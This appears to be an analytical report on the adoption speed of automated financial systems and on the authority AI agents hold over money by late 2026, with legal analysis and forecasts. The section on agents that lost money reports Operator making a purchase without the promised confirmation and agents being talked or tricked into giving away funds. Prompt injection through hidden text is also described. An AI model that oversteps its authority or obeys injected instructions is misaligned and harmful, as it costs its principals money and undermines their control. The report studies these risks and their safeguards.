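Firms decided whether to adopt each of the three systems with the shortest estimated spread times. This probably sped adoption because a firm makes the same decision thousands of times and can spread the cost of automating it. If software costs $500,000 a year to run and saves $50 a loan, it pays for itself at 10,000 loans a year. A household that automates eight monthly bills saves only a few minutes and some stamps, so it has less reason to switch.

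Akhavein and colleagues' results support this explanation within a single industry. They estimated the chance that a bank would start scoring in a given year if it hadn't done so already, which statisticians call a hazard rate. The raw numbers show the idea. At the start of 1993, 94 of the banks weren't scoring, and two of them began that year, or 2%. At the start of 1996, 77 weren't, and 28 began, or 36%. The model relates the length of the wait to each bank's characteristics:

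ln(years until adoption) = constant + b1 × ln(assets) + b2 × (New York) + other factors + error

A bank with twice the assets waited about 13% less time to adopt (b1 = -0.197), and going from the smallest bank in the sample to the largest cut the wait by nearly two-thirds. Banks in the New York Federal Reserve district waited about 31% less than similar banks elsewhere, perhaps because it was easier to find people there who could build the models, but that group had only seven banks. The asset and New York results were both only marginally significant. The version published in 2005 emphasises branches instead of assets, reporting that banks with more branches adopted earlier. Large banks tend to have more branches, so the data can't separate the two effects very well.

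Automated trading also spread unevenly across US futures markets, where professionals made all the choices. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in a CFTC study covering October 2012 to October 2014, trades with an automated system on at least one side made up nearly 80% of volume in currency futures, 62% in share-index and other equity futures, 47% in metals and energy, and 38% in farm products. The gap likely exists because some products give programs more to do, with busier trading and related prices to react to. A general distrust of software can't explain a gap that wide, because the same regulator and many of the same firms were involved.

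Computer banking and debit cards spread among households in roughly half the time autopay took, or less. Bednar and Mester also tracked households that used a computer or the internet as one of their main ways of dealing with a financial institution. Among households that had such an institution, the share rose from 3.7% in 1995 to 65.4% in 2013. The rise takes 14 years if the ceiling is 70% and 20 years if it is 100%. For debit cards, the rise takes 19 to 27 years. Customers can approve each payment with either technology, so some of autopay's delay seems to come from having to let payments go out without approving each one.

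### Did competition speed adoption?

Economists disagree about whether rivalry makes firms adopt new technology sooner. Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power could finance innovation more easily. F. M. Scherer argued that pressure from rivals gave smaller firms more reason to innovate. In a 1984 study, Timothy Hannan and John McDowell found that banks in more concentrated markets installed cash machines sooner, which supports Schumpeter's view.

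Akhavein and colleagues found no relationship between local market concentration and how quickly banks adopted credit scoring. That may be because local concentration doesn't measure competition from distant banks. Scoring lets a bank lend to a business it has never visited, so a bank with few rivals in town could still lose customers to a bank in another state.

Competition clearly mattered in share trading, where the NYSE automated quickly once a rule exposed it to rivals. A study published by the derivatives exchange Eurex also lists competition, innovation and regulation among the causes of adoption, though Eurex has its own interest in fast trading.

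Competition can also limit how far a system spreads, as it probably did for high-frequency trading. According to Deutsche Bank figures in Investment Executive, the firms' US revenue fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014. The bank's analysts blamed relentless competition and the rising cost of equipment.

### Losses, refunds and quick results

Who pays for an automated system's mistakes may affect how quickly it spreads in particular cases, but it doesn't seem to explain the general pattern. Mortgage software fits the idea that people hand over decisions more readily when somebody else bears the losses, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took most of the credit risk on the loans they bought. But trading firms and banks that scored small-business loans bore their own losses and also automated quickly. Robo-advisor customers and target-date savers both bear the full loss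 when markets fall, yet target-date funds reached most of their market and robo-advisors about a fiftieth of theirs.

The ability to reverse mistakes explains the differences even less well. American law gives autopay customers a right to have errors corrected, yet autopay spread more slowly than any other system in the table. Exchanges rarely cancel trades, and Tabb told the Senate in 2012 that they never should, because a firm that expects to be rescued has less reason to test its software. Firms can do without refunds if they expect to save enough money. Refunds may still encourage households to adopt automated payments, as the Direct Debit Guarantee may have done in Britain.

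How quickly users can see results seems to be a better explanation. A trading firm knows by the evening whether its program made money, and can switch it off or change it. A robo-advisor customer may never learn from her own account whether she chose well. Suppose the software beats her own choices by an average of 0.5 percentage points a year, and the difference typically varies by 5 points from year to year. After n years, the uncertainty in her average is 5/√n points, so it would take 400 years for the advantage to be twice the uncertainty.

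Two systems don't fit this explanation. Households took decades to adopt autopay, even though they could see within a month whether a payment had gone through correctly. Mortgage software spread in about four years, although borrowers who default often do so years after the software approves them.

A mortgage lender selling its loans mainly needed to know whether Freddie Mac would buy them, and it could find out from the software in minutes. Freddie Mac did need to know about defaults, but it could avoid years of waiting by testing the program on old mortgages whose outcomes were already in its files. Those tests couldn't show how the loans would perform if house prices fell across the whole country. Fast adoption therefore required quick evidence that satisfied the buyer and the seller, not proof that the loans were sound.

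### Defaults, standards and surges in demand

Defaults seem to raise the share of people who eventually use a system much more than they speed up its spread. Employers' defaults raised the share of plan members using target-date funds from 19% to 68%, but the rise still works out at two to three decades. Direct deposit also spread slowly, even though employers could insist on it. The share of households using it rose from 46.7% in 1995 to 82.6% in 2013, which implies a spread of 34 years if use levels off at 90% and 47 years if it reaches 100%. A default affects new employees at once, as Madrian and Shea found in their pension study, but employers change their plans at different times, and existing workers often keep what they already have.

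A dominant buyer can require lenders to use its system and also make its approval useful elsewhere. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan explain that rival programs could copy Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's published manual rules, but not the private rules inside their software, so a lender that wanted to sell certain loans had to use the buyer's own system. An "accept" also showed other investors that a loan met mainstream standards, so some lenders used the software even for loans they meant to keep. Lenders that specialised in riskier borrowers had less use for that approval and showed little interest at first. Because the same software was available to everyone, this contrast is good evidence that the usefulness of the approval affected adoption.

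The two buyers also slowed adoption by refusing to accept each other's results. Credit scoring spread among large banks just as quickly without a dominant buyer. A common standard can help a system spread, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

Regulation also affected how quickly automated share trading spread. The 2005 US rule that required brokers to seek the best electronic price created brief price gaps between venues, and the fastest firms profited from them, according to the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks. In Asia, where markets had different rules, Brattle Group put high-frequency trading at only 5% to 10% of share volume around 2010. Estimates for the US were above half at the time, though firms could have bought the same computers in either place.

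The annual figures don't clearly show that demand from the 1998 refinancing boom made lenders automate faster. Desktop Underwriter's share jumped from 9% to 22% that year, but whether this was the fastest growth depends on the ceiling used in the fitted equation. With a 62% ceiling, the left side of the equation rose by 1.18 between 1997 and 1998, by 1.13 the next year and by 1.71 the year after, when the boom was over. With a 100% ceiling, the same steps are 1.05, 0.82 and 0.69, so the boom year was the fastest. A surge also needn't last. Robo-advisors gained new customers after March 2020, but the industry's share of the market stayed small.

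The best-supported explanation is that systems spread quickly where firms made the same costly decision many times and could soon check the result they were paid for. Defaults and common standards then affected how widely the systems were adopted. With six systems and at least seven possible causes, no statistical method could separate all the causes, so comparisons within one industry deserve more weight than the ranking in the table. For example, large banks adopted credit scoring before smaller ones, and trading in Nasdaq shares was automated a decade before trading in NYSE shares.

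### What accidents did

Across these systems, the usual response to an accident was to add limits while use continued. Exchanges introduced trading halts and price bands after the crashes of 1987 and 2010, Citigroup blocked oversized orders after its 2022 error, and Congress made lenders verify incomes after the mortgage defaults. Use fell sharply and permanently in only one clear case, portfolio insurance, whose formula failed when the market crashed. Institutions also moved some trading away from algorithms during the financial crisis, but they came back within a year. Finextra's *Algo revival powers surge in electronic trading volumes* reports that the electronic share of US trading volume rose from 32% in 2007–08 to 36% in 2008–09. Restrictions on what the software could do by itself were less common and usually narrow, like the NYSE's curb on index arbitrage. Confidence fell more than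 use did. In Tabb's surveys of market professionals, the share who rated confidence in the market as poor or very poor rose from 15% after the flash crash to 34% two weeks after Knight's failure in 2012, yet high-frequency firms still accounted for about half of US trading four years later. China is a partial exception, because the number of high-frequency accounts there fell under official pressure. All of this evidence comes from systems that had already grown large enough for someone to count their users, so it leaves out any product that an early accident ended.

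## How much authority over money do AI agents have at the end of 2026?

AI agents can trade shares in live brokerage accounts, buy things on credit cards and pay company invoices, sometimes without a person approving each transaction. Most of the products that allow this are less than a year old. In the available figures, agents' share of customers, purchases or money is well under 1%.

### Trading accounts for agents

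Robinhood, a US broker used mostly by small investors, began letting customers connect AI agents on 27 May 2026. The customer opens a separate account, moves money into it and links an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude. The link uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. Robinhood publishes a list of functions, such as fetching a price or placing an order, and any AI program that follows the standard can call them. If a customer tells her agent to keep a fifth of the account in energy shares, the agent can look up the holdings and prices, work out what to buy and send the order.

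According to Robinhood (2026), a customer's agent can trade only with the money in a separate account. She gets an alert for every trade and can disconnect the agent by tapping a button. The terms make her responsible for all losses and include a warning that agents may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. The alert arrives after the trade, so it can only help her prevent later mistakes.

An agent on these terms has the widest of the four degrees of authority, and the customer sets only the total. Customers can give an agent less authority through a setting Robinhood has added, under which the agent proposes trades and the customer places them (Inskip, 2026, *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*). The setting is on by default for Robinhood's built-in agents and off by default for agents that customers bring from outside. Defaults had a large effect on pension savers, so this one may strongly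 affect how many trades agents make on their own.

Many customers opened accounts but put little money in them. Robinhood (2026) announced on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened one, about 0.5% of the 28.5 million funded customers it reported for the end of July (Robinhood, 2026). On the company's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese).

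The average agent account therefore held around $1,700, or less if many more people signed up in October, while the average Robinhood customer had about $14,000. Schwab's robo-advisor attracted about a fifth as many accounts in its first three months but about ten times as much money. Part of the difference is that Schwab's customers are richer, but the small balances suggest most people are trying out agents with money they can afford to lose. Tenev said use and trading were both accelerating.

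Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. This is weak evidence of how much authority the agents have, because the count treats looking up a share price the same as buying the share.

### Seven US brokers, seven sets of limits

At least ten brokers and trading platforms connected agents to customers' live accounts between January and June 2026, according to Chmiel's *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (2026). Some let the agent only read the account, some let it draft orders for the customer to approve, and some let it trade on its own.

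Inskip tested 14 US brokers and found that seven ran their own connection for agents in early November. The seven differ mainly in who gives the final approval.

| Broker and type of connection | Who approves an order | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | The customer submits each one | The agent can only draft orders |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | The agent, once the customer qualifies | Cash in a separate partition, with no borrowing or short selling |
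| Webull, hosted by the broker | The customer confirms each one | Optional caps on order size and a list of allowed shares |
| Webull, run on the customer's computer | The agent | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, unless the customer changes them |
| Robinhood, outside agent | The agent, unless the customer turns approvals on | The money in the separate account |
| Public | The customer approves a strategy once | No cap, and a separate account is optional |
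| tastytrade | An automatic check, which an unattended agent can pass | $50,000 of buying power by default |
| Moomoo | The customer or the agent, as the customer chooses | None specific to agents, which trade in the main account |
| TradeStation | The customer confirms each one | The permissions already on the account |

Unusually, Interactive Brokers lets an agent trade alone only after the customer has approved at least ten trades of $100 or more that the agent drafted over two weeks. Ten trades can be enough to catch an agent that misreads instructions, but they are far too few to judge whether it invests well. The broker launched the option on 21 October but in early November still listed it as planned for customers of its US company.

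A cap on each order is weaker than a cap on the total. An agent that may spend $10,000 per order can commit $100,000 in ten orders, whereas an agent limited to a separate account holding $2,000 can't lose more than $2,000 by buying shares.

Chmiel reports that none of the launches let an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. This protects customers from the simplest theft, in which someone tricks the agent into sending the balance to a stranger. But a fraudster who owns a rarely traded stock could still plant false news for agents to read and then sell them the stock at an inflated price.

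### How a payment protocol records consent

Robinhood lets customers give an AI agent its own virtual credit card for shopping. The customer sets a spending limit and, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*, can choose to approve every purchase or only those above a certain amount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agent never sees the customer's main card number. It also cites a figure of about 700,000 holders of the card that customers need first, but that figure doesn't show how many of them have given an agent a card.

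A spending limit protects the customer, but it doesn't show a shop or bank whether she asked for the purchase. Online payments normally rely on a person clicking "buy". If an agent clicks instead, the shop sees only a request from a computer. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 partners in September 2025. The protocol uses signed documents called mandates to address this problem.

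Suppose a customer wants running shoes in size 9 for no more than $120, and she won't be at her computer when they come into stock. In the 2025 version of the protocol, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent turns her request into an intent mandate, which describes the shoes, the price limit and the date on which the permission expires.
2. She reads the mandate and signs it digitally on her phone.
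3. The agent shows the mandate to shops. A shop that has the shoes replies with a cart that lists the exact item, price and delivery terms, and signs it as a promise to sell on those terms.
4. The agent checks the cart against the intent mandate and, if they match, accepts it on her behalf.
5. A separate service that holds her payment details supplies a substitute for the card number, so the agent doesn't handle the number itself.
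6. The card network and her bank receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and that she wasn't present. The bank can then approve or refuse the payment.

If she is present, she looks at the cart in step 4 and signs it herself, so the agent acts only after approval.

The signature works like this. Her phone holds a secret key, and a matching public key is available to everyone else. Software first reduces the mandate to a short fingerprint, H(mandate), and then computes:

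signature = Sign(secret key, H(mandate))

Anyone can check the signature against the public key and the document's fingerprint. The check succeeds only if the secret key was used to sign that exact document. If the agent or a thief changes $120 to $180, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

A valid signature is strong evidence of what a customer allowed, but not of what she meant. In an example from the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveller set but leaves her one hour between planes to clear customs and recheck her bags, so the ticket is probably useless. More detailed mandates would prevent some of these mistakes, but if a customer has to think of every condition beforehand, the agent may save her little work.

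### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

The card networks have concentrated on identifying agents and limiting what they can do with a card. The central tool of Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, is a token, a substitute card number that works only within set limits and so is much less useful to a thief than the card itself. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the company wants agents to pay with tokens for whichever card the customer has chosen. This preserves the customer's rewards and keeps the purchase on Mastercard's network.

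Visa has a protocol that lets an agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish it from a bot that is copying prices or testing stolen cards. According to Goodwin, Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the customer's instruction, block purchases outside it and keep records of each transaction.

OpenAI's plans have changed more often. In September 2025 it let ChatGPT users in the US buy from some shops without leaving the chat, using a protocol it had developed with the payment company Stripe. The user still confirmed each order. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled this back and let merchants use their own checkouts. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since formed a broad partnership with Mastercard.

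Merchants also limit agents' purchases. Payments Dive describes shops that can refuse agent orders above $100 or exclude luxury goods, and early in 2026 eBay banned agents from its marketplace unless they had its permission. An agent with a customer's authority to spend may therefore find few merchants that accept its orders.

### Shoppers' intentions and actual purchases

Surveys can overstate how willing people are to let AI agents spend their money. Boston Consulting Group, which advises retailers and payment companies, found in 2025 that about 81% of 2,532 people were inclined to use AI shopping tools, Payments Dive reports, but those tools include ones that only search and compare. Surveys also overstated demand for robo-advisors.

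Figures for actual purchases are much smaller. In July 2026 Mastercard cited research estimating that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). If online sales worldwide are about $6.5 trillion a year, agents' share is about $13 billion. The two percentages imply that the average purchase through an agent costs about half as much as the average online purchase. This fits a view reported by Payments Dive that agents will start with cheap, simple goods such as toothpaste and cat litter.

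These percentages probably overstate agents' authority, because they cover purchases that an agent "mediated", which could include many that a person gave final approval. They are also estimates. The networks have better data, but Visa, which processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that the agent business would remain "very small" next to Visa's total through 2027. His caution is fairly convincing, because Visa has good reason to talk up the business and expects to double its nearly 50 live AI partners within months.

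A count exists for one narrow kind of payment, in which agents pay other computers for data or computing time. They usually pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. The crypto exchange Coinbase runs a protocol for these payments called x402. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk reported that x402 carried about $28,000 a day, in payments averaging around 20 cents, and that much of the traffic looked artificial.

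### Invoices, purchasing and treasury

Companies have more reason than households to let agents pay bills, because companies handle thousands of similar ones. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on.

A company normally checks an invoice against its order and its record of what arrived. Suppose it ordered 400 boxes at $12 each, received 380 and got an invoice for $4,800. The agent reads the three documents, finds that 20 boxes are missing and calculates that the company owes $4,560. It can then flag the $240 difference, ask the supplier for a corrected invoice or, if its authority extends that far, pay the lower amount. Older software could do the arithmetic but often failed when suppliers laid out their invoices differently. Language models handle those differences well.

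An agent's payments are easier to limit than its reading of bills. A finance department can issue a virtual card that works once, for $4,560, with one supplier. It can also let the agent pay bills of up to $1,000 alone and send larger ones to a manager, much as banks limit junior loan officers. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting towards whoever decides what the software may do. The card networks want that position because cards have had a small share of the huge market for paying business invoices.

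In purchasing, agents mostly handle small and repeated orders. Robinhood suggests that a small-business owner could have an agent buy a website address, or the ingredients for a cake for less than $50. For larger purchases, choosing a supplier involves contracts, credit and personal relationships, so an agent can save a manager most of the work by comparing quotes and filling in the order, without authority to pay.

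Treasury means managing a company's own cash. An agent might notice that an account holds $300,000 more than next month's wages and bills require, and move the surplus somewhere that pays interest. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, reported in November 2025 that its AI had made more than 26 million decisions on over $10 billion of customers' spending in October. Most of these were about things like whether an expense met company policy. In the same month, the AI moved about $5.5 million of idle cash into an investment account. The $5.5 million is a better measure of the AI's financial authority, and it is about one two-thousandth of the $10 billion.

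### Agents that lost money

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. He wanted only a recommendation, but the agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip. It could do this because his card was stored with the grocery service. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before making purchases. The company acknowledged that the agent had failed to do so and said it was improving the confirmation step.

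In 2025, as an experiment, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, starting with about $1,000. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The shop's net worth fell to under $800. Results improved after Anthropic gave the agent a newer model and better records, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom later that year, reporters persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

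The larger sums come from cryptocurrency, where nobody can cancel a payment:

- In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of money, told it never to send any and charged people to try to change its mind. After 481 failed attempts, someone convinced it that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and won about $47,000. This was a game, so the loss was part of the design.
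- In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that posts about crypto on social media, and used it to send himself about $106,000. The agent's operators moved it to new servers, changed its keys and suspended access to the panel.
- In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for help. It sent tokens with a market value of roughly $250,000 instead. Its developer said a restart had wiped the agent's memory of what was in its wallet. The stranger sold the tokens for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers.

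Better judgement would have prevented the Freysa loss, and a correct memory would have prevented the Lobstar loss, but a limit of $500 per transfer would have contained either. Limits are also the best available protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or invoice that the agent reads. For example, a line of white text on a white background might state that the supplier's bank details have changed. Developers train models to ignore such text, but the training sometimes fails, so the maximum loss depends on how much the agent can send and to whom.

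We can't calculate a loss rate from these cases because we don't know how many payments agents made or how many went wrong. People rarely report an agent that wasted $20.

### Who pays under US law

The rules depend on how the money left the account. Goodwin, which represents many financial technology companies, sets out three sets of them.

Regulation E, which implements the 1978 Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under it, a customer who gives someone the means to pay is presumed to have authorised what that person does with it, even if the person goes beyond her instructions. If she tells an agent to spend up to $200 on a hotel and it spends $900, her bank can treat the $900 as authorised, and she has to pursue the company that provides the agent. She is better protected once she has told the bank that the agent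 no longer has permission.

Goodwin regards this point as largely settled, but one part looks less secure. The regulation refers to a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which software is not. A bank would probably reply that the company running the agent is an organisation, but that argument is weaker if the customer runs the agent on her own computer. It is also unclear how the regulation applies if a fraudster tricks the agent with hidden text. A transfer made by a thief who steals the customer's login is unauthorised, but here the agent she chose would have sent the money.

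Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is broad enough that it arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But credit card holders can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, a customer who refuses the parcel can dispute the charge whatever she told the agent. In practice, the shop usually bears the loss.

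This makes credit cards safer for customers who want to try an agent, but it also gives shops a reason to refuse agents' orders. A customer who dislikes what the agent chose can dispute the charge as a delivery problem, and a shop with too many disputes risks penalties from its payment processor. Large shops can use contracts to pass that risk to the company providing the agent, but small shops usually can't.

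Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wire transfers and other business payments. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it. An AI treasury agent that holds the company's credentials and sends $200,000 to a fake supplier would pass the bank's checks, so the company would probably bear the loss.

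None of these rules decides a dispute between a customer and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to apply general principles case by case, looking at what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Signed mandates should help most, because either side can show exactly which instructions the customer approved. The provider's terms will also matter. Robinhood, for example, states in its terms that it isn't responsible for losses from an agent's decisions.

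Investors also have less legal protection with an agent than with a robo-advisor. Robo-advisors are registered advisers with legal duties to their customers. An agent account at Robinhood is self-directed, so legally the customer makes the decisions, even if the agent chose every share. That position is easier to defend when the customer brings an outside agent than when Robinhood supplies one in its own app. Brokers must still supervise their business and run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market, but according to The Next Web, it is an open question whether agents trading alone for small investors meet these requirements.

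### Regulators in Britain and the EU

Chmiel reports that by June 2026 no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents that trade in private investors' accounts. The main regulators in the US, Britain and the EU were applying their existing rules. Britain's FCA has said it doesn't want to write separate rules for AI, and it commissioned the Mills Review partly to find out where existing rules might fail. The EU's ESMA took a similar view in a 2024 statement, telling investment firms that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI.

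Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published guidance on AI agents and consumer law in March 2026. Its main message was that a business is responsible for what its agents do, just as it is for what its employees do. This covers an agent that a shop uses to sell or to handle refunds, but it is less help to a shopper whose own agent makes a mistake.

Payment law in Britain and the EU restricts agents more directly than American law does. For most online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity in two ways, such as a password and a code on her phone, and must link her approval to a specific amount and payee. A signed instruction to buy shoes for up to €120 from any suitable shop specifies neither an exact amount nor a payee. To pay without the customer, an agent therefore has to rely on an exception. EU law allows exceptions for payments below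 €30, up to a limit on their number or total value, for payees on a list that the customer has approved, and for later payments that a merchant starts under an agreement she has already authenticated. The exception for merchant-started payments works well for subscriptions but badly for a search across many shops. The FCA intends to make the British rules less prescriptive, which would give banks more room to accept agents.

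The refund rules are stricter on banks too. If a customer didn't consent to a payment, her bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next working day. If the bank disputes her claim, it has to prove that she authorised the payment, and the use of the right password isn't always enough proof. But a customer who shares her login details with an agent may have broken the bank's terms, and a bank can refuse a refund to someone who was grossly negligent.

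British customers have two further protections, but it is unclear how they apply to agents. If a seller breaks its contract, a customer can claim from her credit card company as well as the seller for most purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most people tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000. That rule is written for cases where the fraudster deceives a person. If he deceives a customer's agent instead, she might have to argue that deceiving the agent amounted to deceiving her.

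## What do these histories predict for AI agents?

Agents handle so little money today that any forecast of their growth is mostly a guess about speed. A forecaster can start from the agents' present share and project it forward at the measured growth rate of each older system. Robinhood is a good company to try this on because it publishes both its total number of customers and the number who have opened an agent account.

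### A worked forecast for one broker

Robinhood had 28.7 million funded customers at 30 September 2026 (Pawar, 2026, *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*), so the 150,000 who had opened an agent account were 0.52% of them.

On a logistic curve with ceiling K and speed b, the time needed to get from one share to another is:

years = [ln(target / (K - target)) - ln(start / (K - start))] / b

Suppose every customer might eventually open an agent account, so that K is 100%, and the question is when the share reaches 10%. The steps are:

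- start: ln(0.52/99.48) = -5.25
- target: ln(10/90) = -2.20
- distance to cover: 5.25 - 2.20 = 3.05
- at the speed of mortgage software (b = 0.93): 3.05 / 0.93 = 3.3 years, or early 2030
- at the speed of autopay (b = 0.0785): 3.05 / 0.0785 = 39 years, or about 2065

The starting share affects the forecast far less than the speed of adoption does. With the older total of 26.9 million customers that Robinhood (2025) reported for November 2025, the 10% mark would come less than a month earlier at the speed of mortgage software and about ten months earlier at the speed of autopay. The table adds two of the other fitted speeds and some different assumptions about which quantity levels off and at what level.

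| Speed borrowed from | Accounts, ceiling 100% | Accounts, ceiling 20% | Accounts, ceiling 12% | Money, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage software (b = 0.93) | 3.3 years | 3.9 years | 5.0 years | 5.5 years |
| High-frequency trading (0.32) | 9 years | 11 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| Target-date funds (0.14) | 22 years | 26 years | 34 years | 38 years |
| Autopay (0.0785) | 39 years | 46 years | 60 years | 66 years |

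A lower ceiling delays the 10% mark only a little until the ceiling gets close to 10%, and then it matters more than anything else. If the ceiling is 9%, the share never reaches 10%, however fast it grows. A ceiling that low is a real possibility, because robo-advisors levelled off at about 2% of Americans' investments. Four months of data on Robinhood's agents can't rule it out.

The last column measures the share of assets, starting from the 0.06% of Robinhood's assets that agent accounts held in October. This lower starting point adds about two years at the fastest speed in the table and 27 years at the slowest. Share of assets is a better measure of financial authority than share of customers, which gives a $50 account the same weight as any other.

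At autopay's speed, the slowest in the table, Robinhood would add only about 12,000 agent accounts in the next year, after adding 150,000 in the first four months. Either the true speed is higher or the early users were enthusiasts whom few others will follow. The second explanation could be right, because Schwab's robo-advisor drew accounts very quickly in 2015 and robo-advisors' share of the market still stalled.

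### Why the old speeds might carry over

People deciding whether to let an agent spend their money face much the same terms as earlier customers did, since trading firms, robo-advisor customers and now Robinhood's agent users all bear their own losses. The same regulators oversee agents, and so far they are applying their existing rules for brokers, banks and card companies.

Many consumers now show a reluctance like the one Mantel found among bill payers in 2000. A June 2026 post listed on *Retail Trends*, a research page from the retail adviser Forrester, reports that most consumers aren't willing to let AI agents pay for them and that trust is the main barrier. Another post, from May, notes that shopping assistants weren't yet buying groceries on their own.

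Households took up autopay, and the NYSE automated its trading, long after the technology was available. This suggests that the older systems were held back more by people's reasons for granting authority than by the technology. If so, better software will make less difference to how quickly AI agents spread. If the technology had been the obstacle, the histories would be a poor guide, because a much better technology should spread much faster.

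### Four ways agents differ

Earlier systems each did one job, so people had to adopt each one separately. A person who already uses an agent to plan trips or write spreadsheets can connect the same program to a brokerage account in a few minutes. This makes agents easier to try, which may explain the rush at Robinhood. It has less effect on whether customers hand over money, because they still decide that separately for each purpose. A customer opens a separate account for trading, sets a separate limit for shopping, and can refuse either.

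Agents also improve faster. Freddie Mac needed about five years to loosen Loan Prospector's standards safely. Anthropic found that its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. If customers are put off by agents' poor judgement, they could have much less reason to object within a year or two. But rapid change also makes trust harder to build. A lender could test a mortgage program on ten years of old loans, whereas a customer who tested an agent in the spring may be dealing with a different model by the autumn, which makes her results a less reliable guide to how it will perform.

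Payment networks for agents already exist. Shops had to install terminals before they could take debit cards, but an agent with a virtual card can pay any online shop that takes cards, unless the shop blocks it. According to Forrester, Amazon decided in the autumn of 2026 to block Muse, an agent made by Meta, from buying on its marketplace. Walmart has instead opened a gateway through which outside agents can buy for their users, according to CFi.CN's *Forrester研报：GenZ将引领2027 AI代理购物革命* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Forrester's research. Access to shops could therefore depend on a few companies, much as access to the mortgage market depended on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

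These three differences mostly suggest faster adoption, but the fourth, agents' exposure to prompt injection, suggests slower adoption. Older systems had a mild version of this problem. Brokers entered false incomes into mortgage software, and lenders dealt with it by checking the incomes. Checking every web page an agent reads is much harder, and a trick that works on one agent may work the same day on thousands of others built on the same model.

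Accidents rarely slowed automation, but most of them were bugs or typing errors, which a firm could fix once. A thief changes his method after each fix, so this finding may not apply to theft from AI agents. The one product that accidents ended, portfolio insurance, relied on a false assumption about how easily funds could sell. Shopping agents rely on the assumption that an agent can safely both read the open web and send money, and they could fail in the same way if that proves false. Spending limits and lists of approved payees make this outcome less likely.

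### How fast programmers stopped approving each action

Letting AI agents move money resembles programmers' recent experience with coding agents more closely than it resembles autopay. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, such as changing a file or running a command, but the user can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

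The users in this comparison had all signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. So the most experienced of them had gone through 750 sessions in five months at most. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that gives:

- new users: ln(20/80) = -1.39
- experienced users: ln(40/60) = -0.41
- b = (1.39 - 0.41) / 0.416 years = 2.4

At that speed, the share would rise from 10% to 90% in under two years. Mortgage software, one of the two fastest systems in the older set, took 4.7 years to make the same rise with the same ceiling.

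There are good reasons not to apply 2.4 directly to money. Someone who completes 750 sessions in five months uses the agent about five times a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The study compares sessions at different levels of experience rather than following a fixed group of people over time. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise may reflect users setting up the product the way they wanted it. The company sells the product, although its account of the study's weaknesses is unusually thorough.

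Counting uses instead of months makes the comparison more informative. If people relax after several hundred uses, someone who gives an agent one job every working day would reach 750 uses in just under three years. Someone who uses one for the weekly shop would need more than 14 years. This fits the older record, in which firms automated much sooner than households.

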